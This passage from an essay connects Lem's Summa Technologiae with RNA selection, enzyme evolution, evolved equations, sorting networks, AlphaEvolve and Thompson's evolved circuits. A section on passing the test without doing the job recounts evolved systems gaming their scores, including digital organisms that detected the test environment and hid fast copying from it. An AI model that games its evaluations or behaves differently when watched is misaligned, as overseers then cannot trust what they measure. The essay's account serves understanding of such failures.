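Lem regarded *Summa* as a continuing discussion. According to Leś, he revised it for new editions and returned to it in print twenty, thirty and forty years after it appeared. When Polish philosophers debated the book in 1965, Lem replied that he was amazed by Wacław Mejbaum's radical position on black boxes, which he called almost a frontal attack on cybernetics. The information farm is still in the fourth edition, which Leś dates to 1984 rather than 1974.

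Lem's best-known look back is "Thirty Years Later" (1991), which Peter Swirski translated for *A Stanislaw Lem Reader* (1997). In a passage Brown quotes, Lem admits that he had not been "entirely sure" what he was trying to accomplish. Much of the essay is about virtual reality, which Lem had predicted in *Summa* under the name "phantomatics", and about Kołakowski, who had dismissed the book. Paisley Livingston, who discusses the essay in *Electronic Book Review*, agrees with Lem that a philosopher has no special authority on what engineers will be able to build. But he denies that the virtual reality helmets and gloves of 1991 had proved Lem right, because they produced a crude illusion and Lem had predicted one that nobody could see through.

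Lem admitted to a mistake about machine intelligence. In the 1960s he had thought machines would easily imitate the conversation of ordinary people and would have trouble only with geniuses, but in 1991 they could imitate neither. He expected them to improve as chess programs had. Those programs could not yet beat the best players, but he thought they would one day beat everybody. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and machines have since become able to imitate ordinary conversation.

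Lem also explained why so many of his predictions had turned out well. In *Stanisław Lem's Summa Technologiae portrays a grim and sober singularity*, Prisco quotes him as saying that he had expected biology to become "an inspirational gold mine for future constructors". Lem was proud of having seen this early. When George Dyson published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a book about the evolution of machine intelligence, Lem called it decent work but complained that it had come out thirty years after his own. Leś points out that Dyson was developing an essay Samuel Butler wrote in 1863, a century before Lem's work.

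In the 1990s, Lem wrote essays about computers and the Internet, and he called a collection of them *Bomba megabitowa* (*The Megabit Bomb*, 1999). The title recalls the "megabyte bomb" of *Summa*, so the flood of information evidently still worried him. In his remark about the gold mine, he recommended biology to engineers of every kind but didn't mention breeding theories, so the remark doesn't show whether he still believed in the farm as a remedy.

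### Lem and present-day AI

Konior discusses two short passages in *Summa* about a "gnostic machine", which would produce theories with far more variables than scientists can handle. Lem imagines it delivering a theory as a system of equations, and asks, "Would humans be able to do anything with these equations?" Konior thinks such machines arguably exist already, as neural networks that nobody can interpret. Her main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. She says these systems contribute to knowledge "without making it intelligible".

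AlphaFold is closer to Lem's black box than to his gnostic machine. How the network arrives at a shape is obscure, but a biologist can look at the predicted shape, compare it with one measured in a laboratory, and use it to look for a drug. Lem asked whether people could use the equations at all, and they plainly can use AlphaFold's predictions.

Brown reads *Golem XIV* as a forecast that people would evolve machine intelligence instead of designing it, and he notes that Golem "refuses to be aligned". He also thinks today's language models bear out Lem's warning not to expect machines to resemble us, because their strengths and weaknesses differ so much from a person's. But "evolve" is a poor description of training, which usually adjusts a single network, without a population of competing variants. Training is closer to what happens to Lem's computers after they are bred. Lem says that teaching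 an eightieth-generation machine was much more like bringing up a child than programming a calculator, and that the builders tried to give it their values during this schooling.

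## Molecules, equations and programs bred since Lem

Since Lem wrote, chemists and programmers have bred molecules that stick to a target, equations that describe a pendulum and programs that sort numbers. Their methods resemble Lem's farm much more than training a neural network does. The methods come from genetics and computing, with no visible influence from Lem.

### RNA that sticks to a target

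Lem never found a material for his carriers, but RNA could have done part of the job. It is a chain of four kinds of units, called bases, and their order determines the shape it folds into. Enzymes can copy the chain, and the folded shape can stick to other molecules. Wilson and Szostak (1999) explain in *In Vitro Selection of Functional Nucleic Acids* that the same molecule is therefore both genotype and phenotype. A chemist who picks out an RNA for what it does also gets the instructions for making more of it.

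The American biologist Sol Spiegelman bred RNA in the 1960s. He gave a virus's RNA the enzyme that copies it, and kept moving some of the mixture into fresh solution for hundreds of generations. The RNA that was copied fastest took over, and it was fast because it had lost the stretches that the enzyme didn't need. Spiegelman could select only for speed, and he relied on copying errors for variety. By 1990 chemists could make DNA with long random stretches and copy almost any sequence, and two laboratories independently used this to breed RNA for a target of their choice.

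Tuerk and Gold (1990), in *Systematic evolution of ligands by exponential enrichment*, chose an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. The enzyme limits its own production by sticking to a loop of eight bases in the RNA that encodes it. They randomised those eight bases, which gives 4⁸, or 65,536, versions. LibreTexts' *SELEX (Selective Evolution of Ligands by Exponential Enrichment)* describes the cycle. Tuerk and Gold exposed the RNA to enzyme fixed on a filter, washed away what didn't stick, and released the rest. They converted the released RNA into DNA, copied it many times and made new RNA from the copies.

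They did this six times, according to *Aptamers*, a blog post by TriLink, a company that sells random sequences. They then sequenced twenty samples, and nearly all had one of two sequences. One was the virus's own, and the other differed from it in four of the eight places but stuck to the enzyme just as tightly.

A breeder who started from the virus's sequence and changed one base at a time might never have reached the other winner. The few samples with fewer changes stuck less tightly, so the path between the two winners may lead through worse versions. Tuerk and Gold avoided this problem by starting with every version at once, which is possible with eight bases but not with many more.

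Andrew Ellington and Jack Szostak made RNA molecules that each contained a hundred random bases. About 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ such sequences are possible, but their pool contained only about 10¹³ molecules. They poured the RNA through columns, each with one of six dyes attached, and found RNA that stuck to each dye. About one molecule in ten billion could stick to a given dye, so the pool must have contained roughly a thousand that could. A farm can therefore succeed with a tiny sample of the possible candidates if good ones are common enough.

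Copying makes such rare molecules easy to find. Suppose a molecule that fits the dye is a hundred times as likely to stay on the column as one that doesn't. Its share of the pool rises from one in ten billion to one in a hundred million in the first round, and reaches half after five rounds. TriLink says the process actually takes four or five rounds. Lem's carriers never made copies, so they could not have multiplied like this. But the copying mostly reproduces molecules that were in the pool at the start, so the method, like the farm, is largely limited to what it began with.

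Chemists can, with some effort, find out how the winners work. In another experiment, they selected RNA that sticks to ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. After six cycles they had many sequences that looked unrelated, but Wilson and Szostak report that all of them contained the same pattern of eleven bases, in the same part of a hairpin-shaped fold. A short RNA with this pattern and little else still stuck to ATP. Later measurements of its structure showed that the loop wraps around the ATP and buries about half of it. Nobody had planned this pocket, and the chemists knew where to look for it because they had compared the surviving sequences.

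An RNA fits its target much as one of Lem's carriers fits a speck in the sieve. But the carrier has to keep fitting as the phenomenon changes, which makes it a forecast. An RNA that sticks to a dye doesn't predict what the dye will do next, and the selection doesn't produce a general rule about sticking. *Decoding RNA–protein interactions using high-throughput methods* points out that the method favours the tightest binders and isn't quantitative, so researchers can't use it to compare how well large numbers of sequences bind.

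The test can also go wrong in a way Lem didn't discuss. If chemists use whole cells as the target, they get RNA that sticks to whatever is most abundant or easiest to grip on the cell's surface, which may not be what they wanted it to stick to.

### Enzymes improved a little at a time

The American chemical engineer Frances Arnold bred enzymes by adding new variants in every round. In *Tuning the activity of an enzyme for unusual environments*, Chen and Arnold (1993) started with subtilisin E, an enzyme that cuts up proteins, and wanted it to work in dimethylformamide, an organic solvent. They changed the enzyme at random, screened the results, and changed the better ones further. In a liquid that was 60 per cent solvent, one variant cut a test molecule 256 times as efficiently as the original enzyme.

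According to *Looking Back*, a history of enzymes, the improved enzyme has ten changes. Subtilisin E is a chain of 275 amino acids, and there are twenty kinds of amino acid, so an engineer can make 5,225 different single changes. There are more than 10³⁰ ways to make ten changes, far too many to try. But if the ten changes had contributed equally, each would have improved the enzyme by about 74 per cent, which a laboratory can measure. Arnold's method works because, as Ashby explained, a test that detects partial success lets improvements accumulate.

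In 1994 Pim Stemmer began to cut up and recombine related genes, as sexual reproduction does. This let chemists combine useful changes from several variants without understanding how the changes affected one another. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

Such an enzyme is closer to Lem's black box than to his farm. Its makers want to speed up a reaction and can measure whether they have. They can also list the ten changes, but they can't tell from the list why the enzyme now tolerates the solvent.

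### Equations from a pendulum

Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson, at Cornell University, bred equations that Lem would have recognised as a theory. In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), they filmed simple devices from undergraduate physics courses and had a program look for equations that the motion obeyed. The hardest device was a double pendulum, in which a second pendulum hangs from the end of the first. Its motion is chaotic at high energy.

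The program began with random formulas made of the four arithmetic operations, sines and cosines, constants and the measured quantities. It changed some formulas at random in one place. It exchanged parts between others, so that a new formula began like one parent and ended like another. The program kept the formulas that did best on a test and repeated the process.

Schmidt and Lipson found it hard to devise the test. They were looking for quantities that stay constant while the pendulum moves, such as energy. But sin²x + cos²x is also constant, because it equals 1 whatever the pendulum does. So they required a formula to predict how much one measured quantity changes when another does.

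Take a point that moves around the circle x² + y² = 25 and is now at x = 3, y = 4. The left side of the equation changes at a rate of 2y = 8 as y grows and 2x = 6 as x grows. The ratio, 8/6, predicts that x will change by 4/3 as much as y, and someone can check this against the film. (One of them grows as the other shrinks, but Schmidt and Lipson ignored the sign.) The formula sin²x + cos²x doesn't change at all as x or y grows, so it gives 0/0 and predicts nothing. The score for a formula was

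−(1/N) Σ log(1 + |measured ratio − predicted ratio|),

where N is the number of measurements. A perfect formula scores zero. The logarithm stops a few enormous ratios from swamping the rest.

Their supplement, *Supporting Online Material for Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (2009), traces the ancestors of one successful formula, for an ellipse. The first is x + x − c − y, which scores about −1.42 (c is a constant). After ten changes it has become (x + y − sin x)·y + c·x·x, which scores −0.07. A mutation then replaces sin x with x. The two x's in the bracket cancel, leaving y·y + c·x·x, the correct form, and adjusting the constant raises the score to −0.005. The formula with sin x was wrong but useful, because sin x is close to x for small values of x.

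Selecting for accuracy alone would still have produced bad theories. A long enough polynomial can pass through any thousand data points without explaining anything about a pendulum. Lem's sieves had a similar weakness, since they didn't favor carriers that dropped irrelevant details. Schmidt and Lipson's program kept the most accurate formula it had found for each length and returned a list of about ten, so they didn't have to decide in advance how much accuracy to give up for a shorter formula. They then looked for the length at which accuracy suddenly jumped.

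For the double pendulum, the jump came at a formula with 32 elements. Formulas almost twice as long did only slightly better, mostly by adding small terms that fitted the noise. The formula at the jump was

k₁ω₁² + k₂ω₂² + k₃ω₁ω₂cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − k₄cos θ₁ − k₅cos θ₂,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the two arms, ω₁ and ω₂ are the speeds at which they turn, and the k's are constants. A physicist will recognise the pendulum's energy. The first three terms come from its motion and the last two from its height.

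The program took 30 to 40 hours on 32 processors to find the equation for a double pendulum. When Schmidt and Lipson started it with pieces of the equations for simpler devices, it took seven or eight hours. They also simulated a hundred double pendulums with different masses and lengths, and bred further equations for the constants. These contained the number 19.6, which is twice the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared), although the program had been given no information about gravity.

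People could read the result partly because Schmidt and Lipson had limited formulas to 128 elements, so that they would fit on a sheet of paper. That still left about 10¹⁰⁸ possibilities. Even then, they wrote, someone had to do the work of "giving words to their meaning".

People also influenced which law the program found by choosing which variables to give it. Given only positions, it produced the equation of the circle on which a pendulum's weight moves. It produced energy laws when it also had speeds, and Newton's second law when it had accelerations. The choice of swings mattered just as much. When the data covered only fast, chaotic swings of a double pendulum, the program produced the conservation of angular momentum, which is nearly true when the pendulum moves so fast that gravity hardly matters. It produced formulas that hold only for small angles when the data covered only slow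 swings, and it reached the exact law after the researchers combined the two sets of data.

Schmidt and Lipson claimed their program had worked "without any prior knowledge about physics". Hillar and Sommer (2012) dispute this in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*. They first prove that the published test for systems with more than two variables can't distinguish good formulas from bad ones. In that test, the program divides the change in the formula's value per unit of y by the change per unit of x. Suppose the value rises by 6 while x rises by 2 and y by 3. Then 6/3 divided by 6/2 is 2/3, which is the change in x divided by the change in y. The 6 cancels out, so every formula makes a perfect prediction.

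The program did find the energy law, so Hillar and Sommer conclude that it must really have used a different test. They reconstruct a likely one and show that energy passes it because of the standard equations of mechanics. The square of the energy would pass too, so the preference for short formulas probably did the rest. (*Science* rejected their comment, and Schmidt wrote a rebuttal after Hillar and Sommer first circulated the argument in 2009.)

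The proof that the published test is useless takes only a few lines and seems correct. The program's equation for the double pendulum is still right, however the program got it. But if the reconstruction is also correct, the people who wrote the test had put some mechanics into it without noticing. A farm's operators could easily do the same when they decide what a sieve should compare.

### Hillis's sorting programs

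W. Daniel Hillis, an American computer designer, used a machine with 65,536 processors to breed sorting networks for sixteen numbers, which he described in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990). A sorting network puts numbers in order by following a fixed list of steps, such as "compare the third number with the seventh, and swap them if they are in the wrong order". The fewer steps it needs, the better. People had cut the total for sixteen numbers from 65 steps in 1962 to 63 in 1964, and then to 62 and 60 in 1969.

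Hillis bred a population of 65,536 sorting networks. He gave them all the same first 32 steps, which most of the best known networks shared, and filled in the rest at random. The computer scored each network by the share of test cases it sorted correctly. The better half produced the next generation by exchanging parts, with occasional mutations. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 steps, which only matched the 1962 record.

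Hillis found two reasons for this. Once a fairly good network had spread through the population, almost any change made it worse. The tests had also become too easy, since nearly every surviving network passed most of them. So he bred the tests as well. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test cases that scored a point for every case a network failed to sort. If many networks shared a weakness, test cases that exposed it multiplied, and those networks died out. This produced a network with 61 steps.

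Lem's sieves would have benefited from something similar. Operators could have varied the tests and kept the ones that the most carriers failed. They would then have had a good chance of finding the wide pendulum swings at which a rule learned from gentle swings fails, without knowing beforehand that wide swings mattered.

In an interview recorded in 2016, Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, Hillis recalled that these programs were much more efficient than anything he could have written. "I could see all the lines of code in those programs," he said, but he couldn't explain why they sorted numbers perfectly. He suggested that people understand a thing by turning it into a story of causes and effects, and that some things may be too complicated for such a story.

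It is still easy to prove that one of these networks works. Sixteen numbers can come in about 21 trillion orders, but a network that correctly sorts every sequence of sixteen zeros and ones will sort any sixteen numbers, and a computer can try all 65,536 of those sequences. Hillis therefore knew how the search had arrived at the network, could follow every step the network took, and could be certain that it was right, but he couldn't say why it was right except that it had passed every test.

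People can give a reason of this kind for some of the networks they design. Kenneth Batcher's, from 1964, sorts two halves of the list separately and then merges them. It has 63 steps, two more than the evolved network. Hillis reported that he couldn't find an explanation for the evolved network, but somebody who studied its 61 steps for long enough might find one.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

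Hillis's mutations were random, and most were harmful. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, in which a language model suggests the changes. A language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. That text includes a lot of computer code, so the model can write programs.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a population of programs with two main components. The generator, a language model, takes some of the better programs and rewrites parts of them. The evaluator, a program usually supplied by the user, scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, adds that only high-ranking, correct programs go back into the population. To keep the programs from all becoming alike, AlphaEvolve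 can divide them into separate "islands" or reserve places for programs of different lengths and complexity.

This is closer to Lem's plan than to Ashby's. A language model learns from code written mostly by people, so its suggestions already have a lot of order before any selection.

AlphaEvolve is best known for finding a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices, which are tables of numbers, using 48 multiplications of single numbers. The method works for complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, mathematicians then used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known solution to most and improved on several. Others have used it to prove that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately, including a version of the travelling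 salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places.

Google also uses a rule from AlphaEvolve to assign jobs to the computers in its data centres, and says this recovers about 0.7 per cent of its computing capacity. The rule is a short piece of code, which Google preferred to a neural network because engineers could read and correct it.

So a bred thing can still be readable, depending largely on what the candidates are made of. Schmidt and Lipson's formulas were made of sines, squares and products, and AlphaEvolve's programs are in a language that programmers use every day. A reader can delete a term or a line to see whether it matters. Length matters too, and Schmidt and Lipson had to limit it. Hillis's sorting network is short and uses familiar symbols, but it is still hard to explain because a single comparison means very little without the sixty others.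 In the pendulum's equation, by contrast, each term stands for part of the energy, so a physicist can discuss it separately.

AlphaEvolve's users can look up which change the language model made and how much the score improved, but they usually can't say why the model suggested that change, because they don't understand the model. The older methods didn't have this problem. Hillis, for example, knew that his mutations were random. A mathematician who uses AlphaEvolve may understand the finished program and still know less than Hillis did about how the search arrived at it.

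Other programmers have built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents one that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. The system also beats two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of the nine. The comparison with those two is more reliable because all three systems ran with the same budget, whereas AlphaEvolve's figures come from Google DeepMind's own runs. Even so, people outside Google can now breed programs of about the same quality, using language models that anyone can download.

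Lem hoped that a farm would make up for a shortage of scientists. Experience with AlphaEvolve is mixed on this point, because the system can search without a mathematician but needs one to write a good test for the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use the system for mathematics, reports that they spent many months working out what to ask for. They would set up an experiment, look at the results, and discover that they had failed to state a condition or had chosen a reward that led the search astray.

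## Evolved circuits and digital organisms

Hillis couldn't explain his sorting network, but he had a complete list of its steps. A physical circuit can be harder to explain, because its diagram may leave out something the circuit depends on. The best-known example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson bred at the University of Sussex in the 1990s to tell two tones apart. How it worked was largely unknown in 1997, but by 1999 only one part was still unexplained. People still cite it as a machine that nobody understands.

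### Thompson's tone discriminator

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that engineers can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. The chip has 4,096 cells in a square grid. Each cell can combine signals from its four neighbours by a simple logical rule and pass on the result. The settings determine the rule and the connections. Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of the grid, which needed 1,800 bits of settings. This string of bits was the genotype, and the circuit it produced on the chip was the phenotype. There are about 10⁵⁴² possible strings.

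The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz, holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally give the circuit a clock and have it count the ticks in each cycle of the tone. Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. A cell reacts in less than five billionths of a second, and one cycle of the lower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long.

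Thompson started with fifty random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The computer made the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, often joining the beginning of one string to the end of another, and made an average of 2.7 random changes to each. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on a different project.

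Thompson had needed several attempts to get the score right. At first he checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as "on", and nothing evolved. Average voltage worked because it registers very small improvements, the partial successes that Ashby's argument requires. He also had to adjust the score so that a circuit which simply passed its input through would get zero, because otherwise the population got stuck on such circuits.

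None of the first fifty circuits could do the task, and the best put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. By generation 1,100, its output was almost steady for the low tone but still copied the high one. This neat behaviour then disappeared, and by generation 2,550 the output had shapes that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes in the output vanished at about generation 4,100.

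The shapes look absurd because engineers treat each cell as a switch, though it is an amplifier made of a few transistors. Its output normally moves quickly to its highest or lowest voltage, and designers follow rules that give it time to reach one. Thompson imposed no such rules, so selection could favour circuits that used the voltages in between.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant value, and left it fixed if the circuit worked as well as before. He concluded that the circuit used only 32 cells. A few cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. In the *New Scientist* article *Creatures from primordial silicon*, Davidson (1997) counts five such cells and says that the circuit stopped working without them. In his own paper, Thompson reports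 less damage. Fixing one of these cells in the top left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay. Fixing the one at the bottom right did serious damage, but two working connections also ran through that cell.

Accounts of the circuit also tend to exaggerate its fragility. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, write that it worked only at the temperatures in the laboratory. During the experiment, the chip had stayed within about five degrees of 31°C. Thompson heated it to 43°C with a light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening all the windows on a breezy evening. At either extreme, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong value a small fraction of the time. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended on properties of the silicon that change with temperature.

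Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another of the fifty came within 0.1 per cent of perfect, and after a hundred more generations the population had a perfect circuit again. The original best circuit did worse on a second chip of the same type too. It was fitted to one part of one chip, but someone who had kept the whole population could quickly evolve a replacement.

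### What Thompson and Layzell found inside

In 1997 Thompson told Davidson, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works." He guessed that the loops in the circuit delayed the signal and mixed the delayed copies with the original. He and his colleague Paul Layzell then took the circuit apart and published their findings in 1999. Popular accounts usually leave out this later work, as do Lehman and colleagues.

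Thompson and Layzell began by treating the cells as ordinary logic gates, which let them draw the circuit as three connected parts. Each tone switches the input between high and low. When the input goes high, the loops in the first two parts shut down within 20 billionths of a second, and the third part, which supplies the output, also settles. Nothing more happens until the input drops, and the output reaches the right value within 200 billionths of a second after that.

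The circuit therefore responds to how long the input was high, which is 500 millionths of a second for the low tone and 50 millionths for the high one. It needs only one pulse to tell the tones apart. But it is hard to see how a circuit can time a pulse while doing nothing, so Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity. The chip's power consumption fell to its idle level during a pulse, probes found no signals in the loops, and a detector they built to catch very brief signals found none. These results ruled out Thompson's guess about delayed copies. A computer simulation of the circuit didn't work, and neither did a version they built from separate chips.

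One clue came from the circuit's first ancestor to respond to frequency, which kept its output low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. In the final circuit, the first part also starts to oscillate when a pulse ends, and how it starts depends on the pulse's length. The other two parts turn this difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well enough to reproduce it in a simulation.

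The delays on the connections between the parts were crucial. The cells that had seemed unconnected all lay on or next to those connections, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. The extra cells therefore fine-tune the circuit's timing, which is a fairly ordinary explanation for its most famous mystery.

They couldn't find out what stores the length of the pulse. They had ruled out several possibilities, including heat from the chip itself, and guessed that some part of the chip slowly gains or loses electric charge, although nobody designed it to hold any. Bird and Layzell still called this only a possibility in their 2002 paper *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*.

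Although incomplete, Thompson and Layzell's analysis showed that the circuit was very unlikely to suddenly misbehave after months of use, because its logic returns to the same state every time the input goes high. Tests lasting five seconds could not establish this.

### The evolved radio

Layzell also built a board on which a computer could connect components in almost any arrangement by setting electronic switches. He wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set an oscillator's speed with a resistor and a capacitor, but large capacitors are difficult to put on a chip. Layzell supplied ten transistors and no capacitors.

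Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so in his first attempts, where he rewarded only oscillation, selection had nothing to work on. He therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. For frequencies above 60 hertz, the score was

a + k(f_min/f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|),

where *a* is the strength of the output, *f* its average frequency and *k* a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and equals 1 if the output is perfectly steady. With a target of 25,000, a steady output at 20,000 earns 20,000*k* and one at the target earns 25,000*k*, so a circuit gains by getting closer.

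Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. But some circuits scored well without oscillating steadily themselves, by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The test lasted only two thousandths of a second, and the signals were stable enough over that time to earn a good score. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone held a hand near them.

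Bird and Layzell know of only one earlier device that developed its own sensor in this way, Pask's ear. They argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which outside influences to include. This seems right, since a programmer who wanted an oscillator would have had no reason to simulate the radio waves from the office computers.

The radio was easier to explain than the oscillators that did what Layzell wanted. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance he expected in the circuit didn't oscillate. Some of the oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In an earlier experiment, circuits had stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to measure them, because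 they relied on current flowing through it to the ground. He confirmed this by adding the oscilloscope to a simulation, which then worked.

### Why evolved parts get tangled

Thompson explains these results by comparing selection with engineering design. To design his circuit on paper without any restrictions, an engineer would need equations for how every piece of metal and silicon in it affects the others. This isn't practical, so engineers divide a circuit into parts they can understand separately, limit how the parts affect one another, and assemble larger parts from smaller ones. This lets them ignore most of the physics.

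Selection doesn't require anybody to do the equations, because the computer tests the whole circuit at once. If a stray current between two neighbouring cells slightly improves the output, the string that produces that current will leave more offspring, just as it would if the improvement had come through a wire. A tidier circuit with the same output has no advantage. Over thousands of generations, useful side effects can accumulate until it makes little sense to ask what one cell does by itself.

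Selection doesn't always make things harder to understand. Thompson points out that this kind of breeding tends to favor circuits that random changes rarely damage. A circuit with fewer working cells has fewer places where a change can do damage, and he thought this might be why his circuit used only 32. A small circuit is also easier to study. If Ashby was right that a search goes much faster when parts can settle separately, breeders of very large circuits may need some separation between the parts to succeed at all.

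The engineers' restrictions also make a circuit robust. According to Davidson, conventional processors typically work from −20°C to 80°C because the clock gives every transistor time to settle even when conditions change. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range it was exposed to during the experiment, and he thought nobody could reasonably expect more. He proposed testing every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that relying on one chip's peculiarities would no longer be an advantage. He didn't promise that this would work, since nobody can test every combination of conditions.

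### Passing the test without doing the job

The circuits that picked up radio signals met Layzell's test but were useless as oscillators. Lehman and colleagues collected many cases like this from people who breed programs and robots. In one, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground during a ten-second life. He hoped they would learn to walk. Instead they became tall and rigid, and fell over. A tall creature moves fast as it falls, and some somersaulted to go further. To prevent this, Sims had to let the creatures collapse before he started measuring.

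The GenProg system breeds repairs for faulty programs and scores each repair by how many tests it passes. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, and their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers in the wrong order. Hillis's sorting networks could not have done this, because they only compare and swap numbers and can't discard any.

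Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a computer. He wanted to study how they cope with harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

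Ofria found that he had given the organisms the same inputs in every test. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they appeared harmless and survived. He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the normal environment, but copying rates still rose. Organisms could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them only part of the time, at random. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and if it passed, half of its copies would replicate faster. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

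Pierre Marchal, a Swiss engineer, told Davidson that if an evolved circuit has a problem, its makers can add a condition to the test and breed a better one. This eventually worked for Ofria. But the test results had looked fine, and he noticed the problem only because he was also watching the copying rates in the main population, which were supposed to stay level.

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions and were looking for surprises, so the collection can't show how often such surprises happen. They say the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what people meant to select and what they actually selected.

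### Radio chips designed backwards

Engineers now use similar searches to design practical hardware. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University works on radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellite links. Toohey (2026), in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, calls the design of these chips a "dark art" that takes years to master. The group explains in *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* that engineers usually choose an arrangement of standard elements and then adjust it.

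Sengupta's group starts from the electrical behaviour it wants and works backwards to a layout. The researchers train a neural network to predict how a pattern of tiny metal squares will behave. An evolutionary algorithm then varies the patterns and keeps those with the best predicted behaviour. The group has built several working chips this way. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) describes the layouts as defying intuition but outperforming traditional chips. In it, Sengupta says the usual approach leaves designers "limited to the human imagination".

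Others have used the method to design a power amplifier, which strengthens a signal before transmission. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) reports a measured output of about 25 watts (44 decibel-milliwatts) that varied by only about 7 per cent either way across the amplifier's frequency range.

The designers of these chips understand more than Thompson did in 1997. They can use the laws of electromagnetism to calculate how any given pattern will behave, whereas Thompson and Layzell's simulation never reproduced their circuit's behaviour. But the chip designers do not know what each piece of metal contributes, as they would if they had assembled the layout from standard elements.

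Such an account may be difficult to give. In *K-TRAIL*, Saha, Newell and colleagues (2026) added a single metal square to one layout, and the amount of signal passing through it changed substantially. They warn that neural networks often miss sudden changes like this because they mostly interpolate between the layouts they were trained on. A search that relies on such a network can favour a layout just because the network's prediction is wrong, and the layout then fails in a full simulation. Saha and colleagues therefore run the full simulator at intervals during the search, although it is slow, and use its results to correct the candidates.

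They also point out that many different layouts behave in almost the same way. This gives engineers some freedom to look for one that people can interpret, with little or no loss of performance. But they would need to define "interpretable" for the search, and it might find layouts that met their definition and were still impossible to follow.

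## Why trained neural networks are hard to understand

Thompson could read every setting of his evolved circuit without knowing what some of the silicon was doing. A neural network, by contrast, is a calculation on a digital computer, so the people who train it can read every number in it, change any of them and run it again. Yet they can't explain most of what a large network does. Some of the reasons come from how they train it, and others would apply to anything with the same abilities.

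### Gradient descent

The usual training method, gradient descent, lowers the network's error, or loss. Let θ stand for the whole list of weights, as programmers call the connection strengths, and L for the loss. The computer repeats one step:

θ ← θ − η∇L.

The gradient, ∇L, is a list with one entry for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, so the computer moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets how far the weights move.

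A network with two weights can show this. It multiplies its input by *a* and the result by *b*, so an input of 1 gives the output *ab*. Suppose the output should be 6 and the loss is (*ab* − 6)². With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The gradient's entry for *a* is 2(*ab* − 6)*b* = −8, and its entry for *b* is 2(*ab* − 6)*a* = −16. With a learning rate of 0.01, *a* rises to 2.08 and *b* to 1.16, so the output rises to about 2.41 and the loss falls to about 12.9. More steps bring the output arbitrarily close to 6.

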